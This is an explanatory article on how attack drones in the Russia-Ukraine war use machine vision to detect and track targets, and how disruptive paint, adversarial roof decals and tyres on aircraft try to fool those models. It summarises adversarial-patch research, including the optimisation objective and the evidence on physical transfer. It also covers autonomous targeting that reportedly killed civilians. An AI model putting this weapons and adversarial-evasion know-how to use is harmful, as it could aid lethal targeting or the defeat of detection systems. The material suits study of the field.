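# Countermeasures against machine-vision drone guidance, and how the models are retrained in response

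## How does a drone recognise a target and lock on to it?

Machine-vision guidance steers a drone using software that finds, classifies or follows objects in the picture from the drone's camera. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both armies use it on attack drones, small aircraft that carry a warhead and explode on the target. To protect a vehicle, soldiers try to spoil the picture or mislead the software by painting the vehicle in bold patterns, setting out decoys, masking its heat, or creating smoke and glare. Developers respond by collecting images of the new disguises and using them to update, or retrain, their models. Whether a disguise can work depends on what the software does with the picture, which varies considerably between drones.

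The software spread because of jamming. The pilot of an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by watching its video feed, and both the video and the steering commands usually travel by radio. A jammer drowns out both signals with noise. Portable Russian jammers cover roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers. The pilot then loses the drone in the last seconds of the approach. Hills and buildings can also cut the signal, and a delay of two to three seconds makes a moving truck hard to hit even when the signal is clear. The jammer matters little if software can take over the steering before the drone comes within its range. Pilots and manufacturers told CSIS that handing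 over the steering this way makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed.

Machine-vision guidance took a while to work. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates Russia's first use of machine vision to the second half of 2023, and judges that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale by early June 2025. Both had turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. These drones cannot be jammed and need no vision software.

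In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, in a year when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. On 2 September 2026 a defence source confirmed to the defence publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 drones of a single type, the Hornet, in three months, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). This comes from one unnamed source, but even half that figure would far exceed the scale of use in 2024. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, an undated notice, reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones and that more than 70 types of AI and vision system are in use, a figure that doesn't show how many drones carry them.

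### One attack, from route to impact

The Hornet is a useful drone to follow through an attack because it appears to combine all the functions relevant here. The American company Perennial Autonomy makes the drone, which has a wingspan of 2.2 metres, weighs about 15 kilograms at take-off and mostly hunts trucks on roads far behind the front. The company publishes no specifications, and most public information comes from Russian analysts who have examined wreckage. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), written for the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, compiles their findings. The figures below are therefore mostly estimates from the side the drone is used against.

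The flight out needs no target recognition. In Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone developer, says that the drone flies a set distance in a set direction from its launch point, turns along a road that planners have marked on its map, and only then switches on the recognition software.

From that moment the camera delivers a stream of still pictures, or frames, usually at thirty or more a second for drone video. Each frame is a grid of up to several million pixels, which a computer handles as numbers for brightness and colour. A detector processes the frame using a neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It outputs a list of boxes drawn on the picture, each with a class label such as "truck" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The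 software discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold. On the Hornet, according to Shumlianskyi, the operator sees the remaining boxes as on-screen prompts naming the type of object, and chooses which to attack.

A separate piece of software, the tracker, then takes over. It starts from the patch of image that holds the chosen target and looks for the best match in each new frame. As long as it keeps finding one, the drone has a lock. The tracker passes the target's position in the picture to the flight controls, which turn the drone whenever the target drifts from where it should be. This last stretch is called terminal guidance, and it needs no radio link. CSIS's interviewees expected only a hit within a "reasonable radius", so a tank is likely to be struck but perhaps not at its weakest point.

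Russian estimates put the distance at which the Hornet can acquire a target at 300 to 500 metres on average and its cruising speed at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour. That leaves about 9 to 18 seconds from acquisition to impact, or less if the drone speeds up in a dive. Unless the drone circles, an operator has only that long to approve anything. At 30 frames a second, the detector gets 270 attempts in even 9 seconds. A disguise has to work through most of the approach, because a truck missed in one frame may well be detected in the next, when it appears slightly larger and from a slightly different angle.

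Estimates of recognition range vary. CSIS gives an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by ISW said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Differences between cameras and rounding by manufacturers may explain some of the variation, but the Hornet wreckage is consistent with the shorter estimates.

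### Three functions that share one name

"Machine vision" covers at least three separate jobs, which accounts of drone warfare often conflate. ISW, for example, defines it as image recognition that lets a drone memorise the image of a target and lock on to it even when it moves, which combines recognition, image storage and tracking. The Ukrainian ministry separates these jobs more clearly, and the distinction matters for judging what a coat of paint can do against a drone.

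The detector recognises classes of object, such as trucks. It responds to combinations of edges, shapes and textures that were common in its training images of trucks, rather than comparing what the camera sees with a stored photograph. If someone changes how a truck looks, those combinations may be missing. A changed appearance can disrupt recognition more directly than it disrupts the drone's other functions.

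Following a patch of pixels is simpler than recognising a target, and the software doesn't need a class for the object. CSIS describes two Ukrainian products that work this way. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems, the pilot finds a target in the video by eye and activates the lock. The drone then flies to the selected point, even if the target is moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. With a module from the company The Fourth Law, which costs about $50 to $100, the pilot flips a switch, a red square closes round the target, and the software takes control. In both cases the pilot recognises the target, so they can lock the tracker on to a truck that a detector has missed.

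Bold paint offers little protection against a tracker. The pattern is already in the first image patch, so it becomes part of what the tracker follows, and strong contrast may make the patch easier to find again. Trackers are vulnerable to things that change after the lock, such as smoke drifting across the view. Recognition and tracking are not completely separate, however. The Fourth Law's module also runs a neural network that keeps redrawing the target's outline, and an unfamiliar shape could in principle confuse that network.

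The third job is matching the camera's view to a stored image. Planners load satellite pictures or maps before the flight, and the software compares them with what the camera sees in the air. Drones mostly use this to navigate where jamming has made satellite positioning useless. Ukraine's long-range drones fly routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, and an industry representative told CSIS that some of them check their position against preloaded satellite and terrain data. The same method can pick out a target. Nick Turse, introducing Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), summarised a reported Ukrainian plan to close Moscow's airports with about 1,000 autonomous drones a night, each diving at whatever resembled its stored picture of the target. Ukraine had not carried out the plan as of late August 2026.

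Snow, a ploughed field or a new building can weaken stored-image matching by making the ground differ from the picture. Paint on a truck doesn't affect a drone that is only checking which road it is over. Paint does matter if the stored picture shows the truck itself, and the effect may be large because one picture covers far fewer variations than a detector's thousands of training images.

The Hornet seems to use all three. It has a forward-facing camera and a downward-facing one, and Shumlianskyi thinks the second probably helps it orient itself over terrain. Disguising a truck interferes only with the second step, recognising the target. The drone will still find the road, and its tracker will still follow the truck if the software or a person identifies it.

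### What the detector learned from, and how it fails

A detector learns to find and identify trucks from examples. People draw boxes round the vehicles in many images and label each box. A training program then runs the model over the images repeatedly, adjusting its parameters slightly each time to bring its boxes and labels closer to the human ones. The Ukrainian ministry has given domestic defence companies access to 5 million annotated battlefield frames, whose labelled objects include tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. The Ukrainian company ZIR, which sells an add-on camera and computer for strike drones, instead trained its model on open-source data, according to CSIS.

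The range of appearances and conditions in those images is the training distribution. A good detector is dependable on pictures that resemble it. Pictures that don't are out of distribution, but the model still returns boxes and scores for them, and nothing in the output shows that the scores are no longer reliable.

In 2022 a Ukrainian volunteer team, later part of the defence ministry under the name Avengers, trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, vehicles stopped driving past the cameras, and the team had to work with drone footage instead. The old models were much less useful on this footage because vehicles appeared at a different angle, resolution and size in the frame. A disguise also creates a mismatch between the training images and the drone's footage, but it does so by changing the vehicle rather than the view.

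Developers test for this. The Avengers team keeps a validation set of images that the model never trains on. For a given Russian tank, the set includes other colours, camouflage, tanks hidden in bushes and tanks under anti-drone nets. The images used to develop a Ukrainian model may therefore already include ordinary camouflage, but probably not a truck in zebra stripes, at least until one first appears.

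A detector can fail to report a vehicle that is there, which is a missed detection, or report one that isn't, which is a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. In an invented example, a drone passes 10 trucks on a road lined with sheds. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector reports 8 of the trucks and 3 sheds, which makes two missed detections and three false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the sheds but also 3 more trucks, so the detector now misses half the convoy. The crew of a truck that used to score 0.9 then paints it in bold stripes, and its score drops to 0.4. The detector no longer reports it at either setting, although anyone watching the raw video can still see it clearly. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would bring the truck back, along with many more sheds.

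(A score of 0.9 does not mean that the detector is right nine times in ten, by the way. That holds only if developers have checked the scores against real outcomes and corrected them.)

The ministry has published one real figure of this kind. Its Avengers software detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment that appears in the army's video streams. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, which makes the figure hard to judge, since a lower detection threshold would raise the detection rate but also produce more false alarms. The figure is also for software that helps analysts go through incoming video, whereas a small chip on an expendable drone has far less computing power.

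### How much does the Hornet's operator decide?

Sources disagree about whether a person approves each target, and the answer affects what a disguise has to achieve. If a person does, a striped truck or a decoy has to fool both the detector and someone watching the video. If nobody does, the drone acts on the detector's mistakes, so fooling the detector is enough.

Accounts from the Ukrainian side agree that a human operator chooses or approves the target. Shumlianskyi says the operator chooses among the prompts. Khomenko, in *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO–Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, cites an 18 April report by the German newspaper BILD, based on footage and information from the Azov corps. According to BILD, the software highlights objects, the operator approves a target over a Starlink satellite link, and the drone then attacks. The ministry's general position is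 that a human operator makes the final decision on every target.

Kuzyakin, by contrast, claimed on the Russian state channel Vesti in July 2026 that the Americans had handed both the choice of target and the strike to program code, and that the drones could hit a bus full of children as a result. *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026) reported the interview. By October he was playing the technology down, though his account still had no operator picking the target. Lenta.ru quoted him as saying that the Hornet had no "smart AI", only preset navigation and a search for the object types in a database, and that Kyiv used the Starlink terminal to "peek" at the drone's work.

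The Janes reference entry that Rozouvan cites describes the Hornet as capable of "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement", but units may well use it with more supervision. A Russian security source told the news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones fly pre-programmed routes on their own, while some, sent against high-value targets, remain under active control. That does not establish whether the drones flying on their own also choose their targets.

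Both sides have a stake in how the drone is described. Ukraine and its American supplier have legal and political reasons to stress human control, and Kuzyakin was talking to state television about civilian deaths. The BILD material is the strongest evidence because it includes video of targets being marked before a strike, though Azov selected the clips. It shows that at least some Hornet attacks have human approval, but not that all do. Shumlianskyi also mentions cases in which a Hornet changed its target in flight and attacked infantry, and debris doesn't show whether a person or the software made that switch. Perhaps an operator approves attacks while the link holds, and the drone proceeds without approval when the link fails. That would reconcile most of the accounts, but it is a guess.

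### Russian drones with comparable functions

The Molniya, Russia's most common drone of this kind, does much less. It is a cheap fixed-wing aircraft of foam and plywood, and its first version cost around $300. The operator designates a target, and if the signal then drops, the onboard software keeps steering towards a moving object that stands out from its background. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the software does not classify anything and that such homing is standard on all mass-produced versions. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model, compared with about 400 of the better-known and far more expensive Lancet. Paint designed to lower a detector's score would be wasted on a basic Molniya, which has no detector on board.

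It is less clear how much of the Lancet's final approach is automated. One operator said he can switch on an aid called "Ira" in the final approach, which then "takes over and does the job". Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of Lancet strikes on sea drones told CSIS that the flight paths looked more like those of a human pilot.

The V2U is at the other extreme. It carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available detector. CSIS describes it as recognising targets by contrast, shape and motion rather than by class. This is puzzling because YOLOv5 attaches a class label to every box it draws, and a drone running it would be open to the same kinds of deception as any other detector. The evidence on the operator's role is unusually firm here. Ukrainian technicians found mobile-network modems in V2Us examined in June and July 2025, but none in those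 from October and November. An operator cannot approve a target if the drone has no modem or other link.

The two approaches may now be merging. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya with an experimental autonomous targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which cites a New York Times investigation. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, and that Ukrainian investigators who examined this wreck and several others believe they can prove that Russia lets the software choose the final target. Both articles draw on the same investigation, so they count as one piece of evidence, which comes from one party to the war. The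 wreckage itself is more telling evidence. Investigators recovered a Jetson Orin module from it with the object-recognition code unencrypted, so they could read what the drone was programmed to look for, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Ukrainian developers encrypt their own onboard software to prevent Russia from doing the same.

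## Why can paint or a printed pattern make a vision model miss a vehicle?

A pattern on a vehicle can lower a detector's score in two ways. Disruptive paint, such as bold stripes or blocks chosen by eye, makes the vehicle look unlike the images the detector learned from, and anyone with a brush can apply it. An adversarial pattern is computed to make one particular model fail, which requires a copy of that model or a good substitute. Most published experiments study adversarial patterns.

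### What unfamiliar paint does

Painted stripes add strong edges where the trucks in the training images had none, and they break up edges those trucks did have, such as the line between cab and cargo bed. This makes the painted truck unlike the trucks in the training images, so the model's detection score for it may well fall, but this isn't guaranteed.

A change of viewpoint, which weakened the Avengers team's models, can make a detector fail completely. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a widely used detector on aerial pictures of cars after it had trained on everyday photographs. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more vehicles and falls with false alarms, was 0.00. A copy that had also trained on aerial pictures of the same kind scored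 0.45.

Several of these experiments used a random or uncalculated pattern as a control, which is close to disruptive paint, though none set out to test such paint. The results vary widely. Hartnett and colleagues pasted random patterns into test images and saw no change in the average precision of a detector for the Humvee, a military utility vehicle. The larger of their two random patterns cut the aircraft-image detector's score from 0.45 to 0.27. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) digitally covered car roofs with a random pattern, and average precision dropped from 56 to 20 per cent. Some of that loss probably comes from hiding part of the car, which a tarpaulin would also do.

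Covering part of a vehicle can also help the model. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) put a plain grey square on the roof of a simulated box truck, and one model outlined the truck more accurately in 96 per cent of the images. The truck's body was so featureless that the model had been missing much of it, and any object on the roof gave it something to recognise. Someone painting a large plain truck can't know in advance whether the paint will help or hinder the model.

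### Calculating a pattern against a model

Training changes a model's parameters, but a program that calculates an adversarial pattern leaves them fixed and changes part of the image instead. The program pastes a starting pattern onto the vehicle, runs the detector, and works out for each dot whether making it slightly darker or redder would lower the detector's score for the vehicle. It then changes all the dots slightly in the direction that lowers the score and runs the detector again, usually for thousands of rounds.

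A real vehicle needs one pattern that works from every side, so the program uses a different view in each round and tries to bring down the average. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, a paper on covering a whole car in such a pattern, state the goal in its usual form. Slightly simplified, it is:

$$\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\,[\, s(T, c)\,]$$

Here $T$ is the pattern, and $c$ is one set of viewing conditions: the camera's downward angle, its direction from the vehicle, its distance, and the lighting. $C$ is the whole range of conditions, and $c \sim C$ means that the program draws $c$ at random from that range. The detection score $s(T, c)$ is the detector's score for the vehicle with pattern $T$ under conditions $c$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, or average, of the score over all those draws, and $\min_T$ means that the program searches for the pattern that makes this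 average as low as possible. For patterns that someone will print, researchers usually add penalties for colours a printer can't reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring dots.

Leaving a condition out of $C$ can make a pattern much less effective. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated patterns for clothing that hides people from drones. When their program varied the person's size in the picture to represent different distances, the detector missed the person in 93 per cent of test images, compared with 59 per cent without that variation.

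A pattern is also less effective when it has to work in all conditions. Shrestha and colleagues measured this with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle instead of drawing a box around it. When they calculated a separate pattern for each of 24 images, with no printing limits, the model lost 47 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside the pattern. On the same images, a single pattern for all vehicles and views made the model lose 6.5 per cent without printing limits, and 3 per cent when the pattern had to be printable. A picture in which a small sticker makes a truck vanish is therefore weak evidence that the sticker would hide a real truck, unless the same sticker also works on other pictures.

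A low average score can also conceal a few directions from which the pattern fails. A pattern may bring the score close to zero from thirty directions but leave it at 0.9 from two others, and a drone that passes through either of those two gets a clear detection. Lou and colleagues address this by optimising the pattern more often under the conditions where it does worst. In simulation, this lowered the average precision of six detectors from 0.097 to 0.068.

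### From a lower score to a missed vehicle

Shrestha and colleagues report scores for a simulated pickup seen from 42 metres. A detector called RetinaNet scored the bare pickup at 0.904, but only 0.424 with a calculated decal on the roof. This was below their confidence threshold of 0.50, so the detector no longer reported the pickup. The decal hid the vehicle in 121 of the 2,286 images where RetinaNet had found it before, including this one.

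In the successes they examined, the score that remained lay between 0.42 and 0.49, so a developer who moved the threshold to 0.40 would get all those vehicles back. The study doesn't report how many false alarms that would add, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the detector wrongly marks a shed or a bush in 1 of every 1,000 frames at a threshold of 0.50, and in 5 of every 1,000 at 0.40. A drone that watches a road for ten minutes at 30 frames a second processes 18,000 frames. It would raise 18 false alarms at the higher threshold and 90 at the lower one. An operator would have to reject one about every seven seconds instead of one every half a minute, and a drone with no operator might dive at the first shed it marked. (Real false alarms tend to come in runs, since a shed that fools the detector in one frame often fools it in the next.)

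A pattern that hides few vehicles can still help the side that uses it if it scares the other side into lowering the model's detection threshold.

### Printed patterns outdoors

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, ran an early test of printed patterns under realistic conditions. They fixed a sheet of paper about 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep, drove it around a property in the California desert, and had a drone film it, mostly from about 120 metres up. In digital tests, their patterns had cut a Humvee detector's average precision from 0.71 to 0.14 or less. On the real Jeep, they found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended.

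Printing wasn't the main cause of the failure, because the same sheets did disturb the detector in close-up phone photographs. The researchers suspected that size was. When they shrank either the pattern or the surrounding picture to 89.5 per cent in a digital test, the effect disappeared. The pattern's apparent size changes far more than that as a drone closes in from several hundred metres.

This was a weak version of the attack by current standards. Only one of the patterns had been randomly resized during its calculation, and it still failed. The patterns were also meant to attract false detections to themselves and draw attention away from other objects, so the roof of the target was an odd place to put one. The failure is good evidence that a pattern that works digitally can fail outdoors, but it doesn't show that every printed pattern will.

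Woo and Lee report a much better outcome. They had full access to the model they attacked, an older detector called YOLOv3. They placed their patterns on the roofs of three cars. At a site filmed from about 40 metres above, the average score with a roof pattern was between 20 and 34 per cent of the score without one. If the bare car scored 0.9, the pattern would reduce that to between 0.18 and 0.31, well under a threshold of 0.5. At a second site, filmed from about 60 metres, the range was 21 to 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, the same car would still score about 0.67, and the detector would report it.

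In digital tests, strips laid on the ground around the car worked better than a pattern on the roof. Outdoors, the roof pattern worked better and was nearly as effective as it had been in the digital tests, while the strips left between 43 and 75 per cent of the score. The roof pattern's result is the most favourable outdoor result covered here for printed patterns on vehicles.

The calculated design doesn't account for the whole drop in the digital tests, because a random pattern on the roof had already reduced scores by 29 per cent. The outdoor results may be older measurements rather than new confirmation, since the caption of their table cites an earlier paper, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* by Du and colleagues (2022).

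### One decal against thirteen tests

Shrestha and colleagues' study, published in September 2026, is the most informative of the group because of its controls. They wanted a decal that someone could print and stick on a flat roof. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average about 46 per cent less vivid than the ones they had specified. They then calculated two versions of a decal 2 metres across, one using an idealised set of colours and the other using only colours that the printer had reproduced. They kept all seventeen other recorded settings identical and repeated each calculation three times from different random starts.

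Their program had full access to two models, RetinaNet and one segmentation model. They tested the decals on those two and nine others. One of the eleven takes a written description of what to look for, and they tried it with three descriptions, which makes thirteen test conditions. With one description, that model found no vehicles even without a decal, so that condition produced no result. The test images came from a simulated city and showed a box truck and two pickups that had not been used in the calculation.

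Each test had a control of the same size, the ordinary cargo marking from which the calculation had started. The researchers subtracted the number of vehicles a model missed with the plain marking from the number it missed with the calculated decal. On the four detectors, the calculated decals hid between 2.9 and 6.8 per cent of the vehicles that the detector had found before, and the plain marking hid between 1.1 and 4.9 per cent. The net gain was never more than 2.6 vehicles in a hundred. On RetinaNet it was 1.9 in a hundred, even though the program could read all of RetinaNet's parameters. On one detector, the printable decal hid 5.3 per cent of vehicles and the plain marking hid 4.9 per cent.

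The effect was larger on segmentation models. The largest net gain was 0.596, but that model had found only 27 per cent of the vehicles to begin with. In the main run, the gains on the other five ordinary segmentation models ranged from 0.013 to 0.181. Most drone software whose workings are public draws boxes, so the detector results are more relevant.

Limiting a pattern to dull, printable colours weakened it on two of the four detectors and on the model that takes descriptions, but on three of the six ordinary segmentation models the printable decal was stronger. Further tests ruled out the number of colours and their vividness as explanations. When only the hues were changed, the success rate on one model varied from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent. Nobody knows why, so a camouflager can't choose good colours by rule of thumb.

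### How much of the pattern reaches the camera?

The decal worked much better at close range against the segmentation model that the program had attacked directly. From almost straight above, it hid 69 per cent of vehicles at 19 to 30 metres and under 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell from 29 per cent in views from nearly overhead to zero when the camera was more than 60 degrees from the vertical, where a flat roof is hard to see. The decal's effect on the detectors was too small to show any trend.

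Camera resolution explains part of this. Shrestha and colleagues use a simple formula for the number of pattern dots that fall inside one camera pixel:

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

$R$ is the number of dots along one side of the pattern, $g$ is the ground distance one pixel covers, and $s$ is the length of the pattern's side. With 256 dots, 0.056 metres per pixel and a side of 2 metres, the result is 256 × 0.056 / 2 = 7.17, so each pixel blends a block of about seven by seven dots into one colour. The decal is about 36 pixels wide in the picture, and its fine detail never reaches the model. The researchers blurred the pattern during the calculation so that the program couldn't rely on detail the camera would lose.

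The study's simulated camera has a resolution of 0.056 metres per pixel at a distance of about 40 metres. The Hornet is estimated to acquire targets at 300 to 500 metres. At 300 metres, each pixel of the same camera would cover 0.42 metres, and the decal would be less than five pixels wide. The camera would resolve every dot only from about 5.5 metres away, a fifth of a second before impact at 100 kilometres an hour. A longer lens would show the detail sooner, but the pattern's apparent size would still change throughout the approach. Coarse shapes are easier to resolve at a distance. A stripe one metre wide still covers two pixels at 300 metres with this camera, which gives bold paint an advantage over an intricate print.

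### What zero successes in 21 tries can tell

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues printed small decals, stuck them on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each pose with and without the decal. They chose distances at which the die-cast vehicles look as large as real ones do from the air. Of the 24 pairs, 21 matched the altitudes in the simulation. In all 21, RetinaNet found the vehicle both with and without the decal. In one closer shot, outside that range, the decal cut the score from 0.570 to 0.356.

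The decal's true success rate could be above zero even though the test recorded no successes. If the decal worked with probability $p$ each time, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{21}$. That chance is 5 per cent when $p$ is 0.133, so the researchers give 0.133 as an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence. Their simulated success rate for views from nearly overhead was 0.121, just inside the bound. The test did not detect any transfer to the physical world, but it was too small to distinguish a decal that never works from one that works about one time in eight. The researchers estimate that distinguishing the two would take around a hundred pairs.

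Even a bound of 0.133 is probably too tight, because the calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent although they come from only seven poses. Counting each pose once would raise the bound to about 0.35. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors, since a toy's paint and metal reflect light differently and the test used no aircraft.

### Why do other papers report larger effects?

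Several other papers from 2026 report patterns that work far better, including work by Lou and colleagues on cars and by Yan and colleagues on clothing. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs so that they resemble the nearby ground or something common in that kind of scene, such as trees. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a program that makes splinter camouflage for clothing. The program uses a fixed set of colours and can only rearrange the coloured areas.

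In the table, "digital" means the researchers inserted the pattern into images on a computer, and "simulated" means they rendered the object in a virtual scene built to imitate real viewing conditions. The figures are for the model the researchers attacked directly.

| Study | What the pattern covers | Test on a computer | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Whole car | Simulated: average precision fell from 0.53 to 0.02 | Toy car at 1:24 scale: fell from 0.91 to 0.28 |
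| Fang and colleagues | Whole vehicle | Digital: average precision on aerial photographs fell from 98 to 18 per cent | Images projected onto 3D-printed models: confidence fell |
| Yan and colleagues | Shirt and trousers | Digital: detector missed the person in 93 per cent of images | One person filmed by a drone: the pattern worked to varying degrees on five detectors |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | Clothing | Digital: average precision was 0.26, against 0.70 for a random pattern in the same colours | None |

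Coverage accounts for some of the gap between these results and the decal's. In the Fraunhofer paper, a patch of the pattern pasted onto people reduced average precision by only 0.02 to 0.06 more than a random pattern did. Full clothing in the same pattern reduced it by 0.32 to 0.43 more. To get the larger effect, a crew would presumably have to cover the whole truck.

Distance matters too. Lou and colleagues photographed their toy car from 20 to 50 centimetres, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres for a real one. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers 12 metres in less than half a second. By then the drone has probably been locked on for some time, so lowering the detector's score may no longer help.

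Fang and colleagues generate a new paint job for every photograph, but a real truck keeps the same paint when it drives from a field into a village. Their edits also affected chat models that accept images, which correctly identified whether a vehicle was present in 96 per cent of the aerial photographs before the edit and in about 11 per cent afterwards. Those models are very different from the detector under attack, so much of this drop seems more likely to come from the car blending into its surroundings, as with ordinary camouflage, than from a weakness peculiar to one detector.

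The physical evidence in all four papers is thin. None reports a test of a pattern on a full-size vehicle. Yan and colleagues filmed a person from a drone, but they counted every frame without a detection as a success and describe no comparison with the same person in plain clothes, so some of those misses might have happened anyway. Lou and colleagues ran the best-controlled test, using a toy car, with about 1,200 photographs per pattern and a bare car for comparison. They found a large physical effect at short range against a known model.

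A pattern that works may become less effective if its colours change. In the Fraunhofer tests, swapping the colours while keeping the shapes removed most of the effect. Mud, dust and fading also change a vehicle's colours, but the researchers didn't test them.

### What the camouflager has to know

In most of these experiments, the researchers could read every parameter of the model they attacked, which is called white-box access. The program needs this access to calculate how each dot affects the score. A camouflager without it can calculate the pattern against a different model and hope it also works on the drone's.

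An adversarial pattern calculated against one model often works poorly on another because the two can recognize a truck from different details. The pattern suppresses the details that the first model uses, but the second may still have enough others to detect the truck. Lou and colleagues calculated their car pattern against YOLOv3 and tested it on two larger models trained on much broader data. One model's score dropped from 0.90 to 0.74 and the other's from 0.94 to 0.67, so both still found most of the cars. Shrestha and colleagues compared two segmentation models that share half of their design. A decal calculated against one had a net gain of 0.152 on that model and 0.032 on the other.

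There are exceptions, and they follow no obvious rule. In Lou and colleagues' simulation, five conventional detectors had average precision between 0.02 and 0.25, which ranged from almost as bad as YOLOv3 to somewhat better. The Fraunhofer pattern also worked against several generations of the YOLO family of detectors. But clothing that Yan and colleagues designed to fool YOLOv8 hid the wearer from YOLOv9 in only 14 per cent of images, and from a detector of a quite different design in 79 per cent. The camouflager can measure how well a pattern works on the stand-in, but the result is a poor guide to how well it will work on the drone.

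A captured drone could settle the question if its model could be read. Russian forces have taken apart at least one Hornet. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, which cites the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reports that they obtained the airframe and hardware but not the proprietary software. It doesn't say what protected the software. Encryption is a likely explanation, as Ukrainian developers encrypt their own software.

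Even with encryption, the camera and lens reveal how many pixels a truck will fill at a given distance, which would help someone choose the size of a pattern. The processor limits how large the model can be. A camouflager might also make an educated guess at the model, since CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers increasingly build on open-source vision software. A Russian team could download a public detector and calculate a pattern against it, but the version on a drone will have trained further on battlefield images that the team doesn't have, and it may change with the next update. It is unknown how much of a pattern's effect would survive those differences, and the experiments above give no reason to assume that most of it would.

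Ukraine may be in a better position against some Russian drones. If the unencrypted code from the Molniya wreck in Zaporizhzhia came with readable model parameters, a Ukrainian team could calculate a pattern using the drone's actual model instead of relying on transfer from another model. It is not publicly known whether anyone has tried this.

Crews can paint stripes on a truck without any of this information, knowing only that some drones carry a detector. But they can't check whether the stripes work before the next drone arrives.

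## Did tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks work?

It is still unclear whether either disguise has saved an aircraft or a truck. Russia began laying tyres on bombers in August 2023 and painting bold stripes on trucks in late May 2026. These are the war's two best-documented attempts to hide something from machine vision by changing how it looks. There are good reasons to expect both to cause errors in some software, but there is much less evidence of how they performed in attacks.

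### Tyres on the wings

A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95, a long-range bomber, at Russia's Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and along the top of its fuselage. The practice soon spread to the Su-34, a smaller strike aircraft. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* matched a photograph of a tyre-covered Su-34 to a 6 September satellite image of a base about 160 kilometres from the Ukrainian border.

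Some observers thought the tyres were padding against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested instead that they might break up the aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse cruise missiles that compare the view ahead with a stored image. The timing fits both explanations, because drones had attacked Engels-2 many times and Ukraine already had British and French missiles with infrared cameras in the nose. News of a Ukrainian missile said to have a similar seeker also emerged at about the same time.

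In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion of AI that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took this as official confirmation of what Russia was trying to do.

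The remark is weaker evidence than that headline suggests. Moore was describing how vision models in general handle a picture of a plane from above, and did not name a model, give a failure rate or cite a missile that had missed. A model that labels planes in overhead pictures may fail in different ways from a seeker that matches an infrared view to a stored one. Still, Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example", which suggests that people in the field already knew of the effect and perhaps that classified examples exist. Moore's larger complaint was that if retraining a model takes six months, the other side can put something else on the wings the next day.

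Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, drew much wider attention to the tyres but did not settle whether they work. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* calls that "anyone's guess", and Russia has not commented.

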